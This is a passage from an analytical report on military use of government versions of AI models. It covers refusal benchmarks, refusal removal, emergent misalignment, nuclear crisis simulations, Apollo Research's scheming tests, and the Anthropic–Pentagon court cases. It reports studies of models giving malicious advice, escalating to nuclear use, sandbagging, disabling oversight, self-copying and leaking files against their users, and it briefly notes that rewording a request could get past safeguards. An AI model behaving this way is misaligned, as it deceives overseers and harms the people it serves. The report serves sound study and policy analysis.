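| Open-weight model on government servers | Any refusals the agency kept, and any filters it added | Any logs the agency set up | The agency | The agency |

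The public version of Claude would probably refuse the analyst's request, since Anthropic trains it to respect values such as individual privacy and political freedom. The analyst might get an answer by presenting the task as summarizing customer records. Anthropic's safeguards might still catch this, and the company could then investigate, but it might not realize that the user worked for the military unless the account showed it.

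Outsiders can't predict whether Claude Gov would refuse the request. Anthropic trained it to cooperate with intelligence work, but it may still be cautious about Americans' privacy. If it answered, the monitor would record a score and the analyst would get her profiles. The contract might not prohibit this, because forty people are arguably too few for "mass" surveillance. Anthropic couldn't argue otherwise, because it wouldn't know about the request.

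The contract is clearer for OpenAI's service, because it covers deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data. But some of the forty may be foreign visitors, whom the rule probably does not protect. A classifier would have to recognize the request as surveillance from a list of names without citizenships. If it succeeded, it might block the answer or alert a cleared researcher, who could ask the Department for an explanation. The analyst's superiors might reply that they had a foreign intelligence purpose. The researcher could not easily check this, and the forty people would probably never hear about it.

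With the open-weight model, the outcome depends entirely on the agency. It could remove the refusals and keep no logs, or it could build better safeguards than any developer could, because it knows who the analyst is and which case she is working on. For example, its software could hold every request that names a US resident until a lawyer approves it. But the officials in charge of those safeguards can switch them off, and they may be the same officials who want the profiles.

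### How much control the military can accept

Developer oversight makes the military more dependent on the developer. In its February statement, Anthropic said that the Department and other national security agencies used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and other critical work. After the Department excluded Anthropic in March, the Department's chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove the company's products. The Department could keep running Claude during that time without trusting Anthropic, because the company could not turn it off.

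A service like the one OpenAI describes would make such a break more dangerous. A developer that runs the safety stack might be able to block requests on the day a dispute began, and a well-meant classifier update could also stop legitimate work at a bad moment. Michael's fear of interference mid-operation was unfounded for Claude Gov, but it would be more reasonable if the developer controlled live filters. The Department accepted OpenAI's terms on the same day that it moved against Anthropic, so either the Department trusted OpenAI more or OpenAI's control is narrower than the announcement suggested.

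The Department could let Anthropic staff with security clearances read Claude Gov's risk scores without letting them block prompts. Anthropic would then know if Department staff were using its model for something it had forbidden, and the Department would not risk losing the model in combat. The objection is that prompt logs would reveal current operations to Anthropic's employees. Limiting access to a few cleared people, or showing them only prompts about Americans, would reduce that risk.

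A developer's power to block use of its model is easier to justify for some tasks than for others. If a classifier wrongly holds up forty profiles of US residents for a day, the delay usually does little harm, and an official can correct the mistake. If it wrongly blocks a summary of incoming missile warnings, people may die before anyone can fix it. The Department could accept a developer's live filters on systems that handle Americans' data and refuse them on systems that support combat. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published terms that make this distinction.

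## What reduced refusals do to a model, and who tests for it

Outsiders cannot test government versions, so most of the evidence about reducing refusals comes from experiments on public and open-weight models. These experiments show how often ordinary models hinder military work and what else tends to change when refusals are removed, but not how Claude Gov behaves.

### How often public models refuse military requests

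EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military, asked US Army veterans to write 221 questions that service members commonly ask and that models were likely to refuse. The main author had spent 20 years in the special forces. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put the questions to 31 public models. Outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

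| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected, left blank or lacked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 19.9 |
| Grok 4 | 42.1 | 45.1 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 |

Blank responses made up nearly two-thirds of the last figure for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and they probably came from filters that a developer could switch off for a government customer.

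These rates are a poor guide to how often models refuse ordinary staff work, because the veterans picked questions that were likely to cause trouble. EdgeRunner also sells military models, so it has a commercial reason to present the problem as serious, and it keeps the veterans' questions private. But it also reported that its own EdgeRunner 20B, fine-tuned for military use from an open-weight OpenAI model, refused 96.7 percent of the questions. Teaching a model about military subjects evidently doesn't remove its refusals.

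Models almost never refuse when the questions are about rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from the US law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. The highest refusal rate was 1.7 percent, and most models refused nothing. The researchers deliberately kept violent content out of the questions, but a few smaller models still refused questions containing terms such as "engage" or "hostile intent".

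Requests for a plan of action fall somewhere between. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 8.1 percent. All three refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused similarly violent scenarios set in the former Soviet region. The refusals seem to depend partly on how politically sensitive a conflict is, which is a poor guide to how dangerous an answer would be.

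Whether a model refuses can also depend on how the request is worded. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Trained refusals can therefore block an honest officer who asks plainly and fail to stop someone who disguises the request.

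A model that refuses less does not necessarily give more unlawful advice. Li and colleagues also scored how often the models' recommendations complied with the law of war. Claude Opus 4.6 refused the least of the three closed models and complied the most, at 92 percent. But the three smallest models refused almost nothing and complied only 31 to 39 percent of the time, sometimes approving strikes on hospitals, so Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusals and legal compliance are unrelated. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the three models that graded the answers were also being tested. Most violations happened when a model failed to notice that a legal rule applied, and a developer can train a model to notice such rules without training it to refuse.

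### What else changes when someone removes the refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues edited EdgeRunner 20B's parameters directly to suppress refusals. This method is cruder than the fine-tuning Anthropic describes for Claude Gov, because the model gets no examples of good answers to learn from. The edited model answered 69.5 percent of the veterans' questions, up from 3 percent, and its scores on tests of military knowledge fell by only 2 percent on average.

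Raising the answer rate further, to 93 percent, lowered military scores by 14 percent and general scores by 5.6 percent. Scores fell by 8 percent on one test for combat medics and by 24 percent on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft. The edited model's reasoning was as long as before but wrong more often, so a user would have had little warning of the errors. Other changes to a model's parameters can also do damage. When Li and colleagues compressed a small Llama model to run faster on portable hardware, its compliance with the law of war fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent.

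FitzGerald and colleagues concluded that developers should build military models without refusal training from the start. OpenAI has made research models roughly like this. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o after OpenAI had removed refusals from its training data and then rewarded it for answering every query (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). On prompts designed to bring out bad behavior, 7 percent of its answers counted as misaligned, meaning they showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. These answers were mostly in a few areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and the model showed no general malice.

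This is the best public evidence on what happens when a developer leaves refusals out of training. It is fairly reassuring about a model that a few hundred cleared analysts use for defined tasks, but less so about a platform with more than a million users, some of whom will be in distress.

Removing refusals can also affect tasks that have nothing to do with them. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open-weight models with copies whose refusals a third party had edited out. He gave all four the same briefings on 60 Polish stocks and asked whether each stock would rise or fall over the following week, collecting 21,600 decisions. None of the models refused, so any difference between a model and its edited copy was a side effect of the edit.

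The edited copies predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one pair and 7.4 in the other. When Fafuła asked the models to criticize their own decisions, the edited copies used fewer words expressing doubt. In one pair, the rate fell from about 3.5 per 100 words to 1.3. Stated confidence fell slightly in one pair and rose in the other, so a tester could not have predicted the direction of the change from results on a different model.

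Fafuła chose his list of doubt words only after the experiment had begun, and predicting stock prices is very different from intelligence work. But intelligence reports depend on words like "possibly" and "unconfirmed". If a government version of a model dropped some of them, its summaries would be misleading, and a test that only counted refusals would not detect the problem.

### Emergent misalignment

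Fine-tuning a model on bad examples of a narrow task can change its conduct in unrelated areas, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a quick way to make money and advocated the eradication of humanity. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

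According to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time on eight questions the team had picked as interesting, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

In a control experiment, the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had probably learned from what the examples implied about the assistant who wrote them. Secretly giving users unsafe code implies that the assistant is malicious, but providing it to a teacher for a course does not.

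Studies of models' internal activity support this explanation. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero.

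Newer studies differ on how common the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had nearly mastered the task. Stopping training early prevented it while keeping, on average, 93 percent of the skill.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (November 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 sets of training data. On a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behavior, the models' average shifts ran from 0.001 to 0.565. Model size didn't predict the shift, but the largest model had only 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects. Developers probably build government versions from much larger models.

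Domingues and colleagues also found that models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight standard questions but gave more discriminatory answers on a larger test. A developer that checked a new government version with only the standard questions might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

These findings matter for government versions because reducing refusals is a kind of narrow fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a defense ministry that trains a model to refuse less and accidentally gets one that deceives its users. Some of the training examples would contain help that is harmful if given to other people. If they showed an assistant explaining bombs to anonymous strangers, the model might learn that it is the kind of assistant that helps with attacks. The security-course result suggests that the risk would be much smaller if the examples made clear that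 the person asking was a bomb-disposal officer.

None of these experiments shows that any government version is misaligned. The researchers caused misalignment by training models on wrong or harmful answers, whereas an agency wants correct and useful ones. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, misalignment hardly increased. OpenAI's model without refusal training showed no general malice.

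Developers can also fix the problem once they notice it. Wang and colleagues restored one misaligned model with about 200 harmless examples. But when they trained reasoning models with a grader that rewarded bad advice, the versions without refusal training became more misaligned than the ordinary ones. A government version might therefore be more vulnerable if later training went wrong.

### How models behave in simulated crises

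A model that refuses little could end up advising officers during a crisis, so its judgment matters as well as its willingness to answer. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

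No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 reached tactical use in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one, so a test with only open-ended scenarios would have made it look cautious.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, had less alarming results. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, varied which country the model was advising, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent.

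The two studies used mostly different models, but their formats probably explain more of the gap between their results. Payne's models faced an opponent for many turns in a game that one side would win. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single choice from a list, with no opponent. Real advice would differ from both, because an officer can ask follow-up questions and reject the answer. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 experiment in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China.

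Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for buyers may be that the models' answers were inconsistent. They gave each model every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

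The models' choices also varied by country. They chose a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The difference may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so it isn't necessarily a bias.

These results come from public models. Nobody has shown that reducing refusals makes a model more warlike, but it can change the model's judgment on something as unrelated as stock prices. Developers should therefore repeat crisis tests on the government version instead of relying on the public model's scores.

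### Who tests a government version

The developer tests the model first. Anthropic said its Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". No developer appears to have published test results for any government version.

Safety tests for public models normally check that the model refuses dangerous requests. Claude Gov is designed to refuse less, so it should do worse on some of these tests. Anthropic must have accepted lower scores or set a different standard, and it has not said which. Tests for deception or sabotage don't have this problem, because a government customer wants the same result as everyone else. Anthropic could probably publish those scores without revealing anything secret.

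The Department runs its own tests before installing a new version, but officials have said little publicly about how they check models for safety. While reporting *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked how officials had checked the four companies' models before the 2025 awards. A defense official replied that the Department would assess risks as part of the prototyping work and declined to elaborate.

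Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first head of the Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, called the reply a missed opportunity. He was happy for staff to experiment, but thought operational use required both the companies' own test results and government testing. He also said the government could do much more if it had the models' parameters. An Anthropic official told DefenseScoop that the company does not share them.

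The Department's independent Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the Department had recently cut the office in half. It is unclear whether the office has tested any frontier model. With half the staff, it would have to take people off weapons programs to test one.

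The main testing body outside the Department is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the center to help refine the Department's guidance on responsible AI and write a standard for testing AI in the intelligence agencies. The center can therefore influence what testers look for, but it cannot stop the Department from using a model.

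Academic tests such as ARMOR 2025 could fill part of the gap. The US Office of Naval Research helped pay for it, and Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officers use it to screen models before buying them. Someone with access to the government version of a model would still have to run the test.

### Whether the timetable allows for testing

Khlaaf mainly objected to the speed of the four agreements, telling DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment typically take far longer than the Department spent on them. Judging by published evaluations, she thought the commercial models would probably fall short of the usual standard for critical military systems. She also stressed that an independent party should confirm the companies' claims, as the military has long required.

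Prototype agreements are meant for trying things out, and Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts need no formal testing. But she argued that experiments carry their own risks. If the Department fine-tunes a model on sensitive data, someone who can query the model may be able to extract some of that data. Even in paperwork, small errors can build up and eventually affect a decision about where to strike. Trial and use were also hard to separate, because agencies had been running Claude Gov on classified networks since March 2025, months before the Department signed its agreement with Anthropic.

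However, developers release better models every few months, so a year of testing would leave staff with outdated ones. ChatGPT Mil took about half a year to prepare, but much of the work officials described involved security and computing, and it's unclear how much time went into the model's behavior. A reasonable compromise would be to start quickly with low-risk tasks and require more evidence before each step toward combat.

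### Apollo Research's proposal

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, proposed something similar in October 2025. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) starts from two principles already in the Department's policies, reliability and governability. A reliable system does what it should and avoids undesirable behavior, and people can shut down a governable system if it misbehaves.

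They argue that no existing test can prove a model reliable, so testers should look for evidence against it, as in a background check. Their main concern is scheming, which means pursuing goals that people did not intend while hiding it. They want agencies to test at least whether a model will do any of the following:

- disable the software that oversees it
- try to copy itself to another computer
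- deliberately do badly on a task or test
- sabotage a task or system
- secretly pass information to outsiders
- cheat to get a good score
- secretly gain access to restricted tools
- lie about its actions or abilities

Some of these risks matter more for governments than for other customers. Pistillo and Stix point out that a model can follow its developer's values and still work against the agency using it. For example, a model trained to protect privacy might object to intelligence gathering and leak the files. It might also appear to cooperate while doing a poor job. That would be worse than an open refusal because the analyst would not know to look elsewhere. Testers should check whether a government version performs as well on tasks it used to refuse as on similar harmless ones.

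Pistillo and Stix also recommend testing governability with control evaluations, in which testers assume the model is trying to escape oversight and check whether the safeguards around it would hold. These evaluations would be especially useful for Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block anything.

The tests would begin in a controlled environment and continue in realistic conditions, at first with unclassified information and few permissions. Agencies would send the model back to the lab if it showed any worrying behavior. They would write down the results they expect beforehand, which would make it harder to lower the standard after a popular model failed.

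Pistillo and Stix also suggest that, before the government finishes its new guidance, the Department could make these tests part of the success criteria in its prototype agreements and award production contracts only to companies whose models pass. This would not need a new law, because a company must already complete its prototype successfully to get a production contract without a new competition. The Department had signed the four agreements by then, but it could amend them to add the tests.

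The proposal has some weaknesses. Apollo would benefit if the government bought more of the kind of testing it does. Pistillo and Stix acknowledge that future models may be able to tell when someone is testing them, and such a model could behave well only during the test. Their list also focuses on deliberate misconduct, so it would not catch a model that overlooks a hospital's protected status or one that has become slightly too optimistic.

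The developer could help with those problems by giving the public and government versions the same few thousand prompts on legal judgment, crisis advice, medical facts and other subjects, and looking for unintended differences. This comparison would need no classified data, and the Department could ask for the results before installing each new version.

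## What happens when developer and government disagree about limits

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms ordinarily lets the contract lapse and buys from someone else. The Department could have done this when Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, but it instead declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic sued, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Department had acted lawfully. Most of the known facts come from the court record, especially the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government left many of them uncontested.

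### From talks to an ultimatum

Talks over putting Claude on GenAI.mil began in fall 2025. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Judge Lin found these private exchanges remained respectful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Also in February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied that the Department wanted to use AI for either purpose, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

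At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and other agencies. He warned that the Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

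The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies fill national defense orders before their other work. It mostly gives the government priority in buying things a company already sells, but Hegseth wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic had refused to offer anyone. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage restrictions were such terms. No court considered the question, because the Pentagon never invoked the act.

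The two threats are hard to reconcile, because a designation would mean that Anthropic was too dangerous to buy from, while an order under the Defense Production Act would mean that the Department couldn't do without it. They make more sense as negotiating tactics, since each made it harder for Anthropic to refuse. But the law allows a designation only where there is a real risk, and Lin later treated the contradiction as evidence that the Department did not believe in the risk it described.

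On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

### The break

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Department would have six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation in his own post and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

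Taken literally, this meant a company selling boots to the Army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported that part of the order. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, published by the law firm Wiley, reports that the lawyers also told Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Department. A contractor could also use it under a general license to write software for a national security system.

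OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks within hours of the break. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater".

Civilian agencies also obeyed the president's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the regulator of the federal mortgage companies announced it was ending all use. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use a Claude model the next day.

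The formal justification came afterward. Michael finished his memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the designations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received its letter from Hegseth the same day.

### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two statutes, one for each designation. Both let the Department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk" and were meant for threats such as hidden malicious code. They differ in scope, wording, and where a company can challenge them.

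| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Government information technology more broadly |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
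| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1 |

Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 act allows an excluded company to go straight to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the notice. Section 3252 has no such route, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section in an ordinary trial court, together with the two social media orders. It filed both cases on March 9.

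The D.C. Circuit therefore had to decide only whether the Department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Lin also had to decide whether the president could ban Anthropic from the whole government and whether Hegseth could forbid private companies to deal with it.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, which she read as covering covert acts by hostile parties. Michael had written that Anthropic met the definition because its contract terms would give it an "operational veto." Lin answered that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on its terms or asking probing questions. If it did, the Secretary could use the statute against any company he found difficult.

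The Department had also skipped steps that the law requires. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and to explain to Congress which measures he had considered. His six identical letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation. Under the Department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with the company.

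On free speech, Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions and, if so, whether the government would have done the same without them. She found direct evidence in Michael's memo, where he had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government couldn't show that it would have gone so far over the contract terms alone.

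At the July 30 hearing, Lin asked a government lawyer whether it would violate the First Amendment to cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

Lin also held that the Constitution entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the Department's listing of the Chinese technology company Hesai as a "Chinese military company". A hearing would have been useful here because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation, and the company could easily have explained why it can't reach a deployed model.

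Lin set aside the Section 3252 designation and decided to issue a permanent injunction, a court order forbidding the government to carry out the challenged actions. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies won on particular claims because they had taken no final action. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. Under her ruling, the Department can still stop buying Claude, as long as it does so lawfully.

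### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington judges were less sympathetic. The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of April 8 denied Anthropic's request to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case, but acknowledged that it raised "novel and difficult questions". The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with how the Department gets AI during an active military conflict. At the May hearing, both Trump appointees on the panel returned to the unpredictability of AI, and Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

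On September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, ruled for the Department. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) reproduces long passages of the opinion. Katsas accepted that "manipulate" can mean to control or operate something, whatever the motive, as a person manipulates a doorknob, so Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. He found "ample support" for the Department's view of the risk in these refusals and in the dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which had left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

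This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the refusals that government lawyers cited in California came from the CDC's commercial model, and Amodei had already told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to take its meaning from the words around it, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Read this way, it covers intentional subversion by deceptive means, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in its contracts. She would have ruled that the 2018 act did not authorize the designation.

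Both readings have some support in the wording. "Extract data" is also on the list and need not involve malice. In 2018 Congress also chose "any person" and "manipulate" where the older statute has "an adversary" and "subvert", which suggests it wanted a broader law. But the majority's reading has few limits. Every developer decides through training what its model will and won't do, so under that reading every frontier model comes from a company that "manipulates" it. The Department would still have to find a significant risk to national security, but the panel was very deferential about that finding. Henderson's reading seems to fit a law about supply-chain attacks better.

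The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Katsas considered it enough that the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterward. The 2018 act lets an agency delay the usual advance notice for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic (2026) stated in its brief that it received the full determination on March 19, ten days after it sued. Anthropic asked the Department to reconsider, and the Department refused in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

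### Whether the government punished speech

The two courts considered the same events but disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas noted that Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and that the Department had still given it a prototype agreement and sought to expand the relationship. The Department acted only after Amodei refused its contract term, so its reason was the refusal rather than the advocacy, according to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

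Lin made a similar argument in the other direction, noting that the restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Department had cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude. She thought the new element in February was the public quarrel.

The timing doesn't show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's refusal or its public statements, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. The refusal alone probably explains why the Department wanted to stop using Claude, but not why the housing regulator had to stop or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. The free-speech claim is therefore stronger against the broad orders that Lin reviewed than against the narrower exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. Michael's complaint about the press is still a problem for the government in both cases, because his memo was the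 main justification for acting. Henderson did not decide the free-speech question.

### Where the appeals stand

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel's decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court grants few such requests, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one likely to succeed. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

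The request was still pending in late November. If the court grants it, that will ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment, but the designation will probably stay in force until the full court rules, because the judges refused to suspend it in April.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin, both appeals courts' statutory rulings could stand because they would have interpreted different statutes. Their free speech rulings would conflict more directly, which could interest the Supreme Court.

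For now, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Department's systems, including those that contractors supply, and Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and with contractors on their private projects.

### Could the Department have bought elsewhere?

The government has a serious argument about command. An officer who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work, and a supplier that reserves the right to forbid lawful uses makes this less certain. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in Washington, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. Katsas described the danger that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. He also acknowledged that an unconstrained model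 might invent targets, and held that the president and the Secretary must balance the two dangers.

Government lawyers also made an argument about trust, telling Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't fully evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). A buyer that can't inspect a product has to rely on the supplier, and it may reasonably refuse to rely on one it suspects of putting its own views first.

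This is a good reason to change suppliers, but a weaker reason for a designation. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors to choose from, and Lin emphasized that the Department is free to choose its AI supplier. Anthropic was offering to help with the move, and the Department could have written "any lawful use" into its next contract and given the work to a company that accepted it.

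The government replied that ending its own contracts wouldn't remove Claude from products that other contractors supply. This was a real gap, because the Department mostly got Claude through companies like Palantir. But Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has formally barred. The government's lawyers had also said that, even without the Section 3252 designation, the Department could tell its contractors not to use Claude. Doing so would have damaged Anthropic's reputation much less.

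The trust argument also applies to every supplier, as the lawyers had in effect conceded, so the case against Anthropic depended on evidence about the company's intentions. That evidence was mainly its negotiating position, its public statements and one executive's question to a contractor. A company planning to sabotage its model secretly seems unlikely to announce its objections to the customer first.

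### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025, Microsoft restricted a state customer on its own initiative. That August, The Guardian, working with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company had said that a review of its work for the Israeli military found no breach of its terms.

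After the report, Microsoft ordered a second review. On September 25, 2025, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defense ministry. He said Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the report in its own business records, without reading the customer's files. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

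Because Microsoft ran the servers, it could turn off particular services without the customer's permission and leave the rest of the relationship unchanged. Anthropic has no such control over Claude Gov, so it could only refuse to sign a new contract.

Microsoft ran the servers, but its first review missed the surveillance, and journalists with sources inside the unit found it. A developer with less access than Microsoft would depend even more on outsiders, and a classified American program would be harder for journalists to investigate.

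The effect on the customer was also limited. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data center soon after the first report and planned to use Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped its own part in the surveillance, but a state with other suppliers could probably continue it.

The two suppliers also faced different risks. Microsoft was restricting a foreign ministry that had little power over its business in the United States. Anthropic's customer was its own government, which could turn other agencies, defense contractors and investors against it. An American developer that discovered a similar breach by the Department would have to consider whether it might be targeted next.

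### Who had the stronger position

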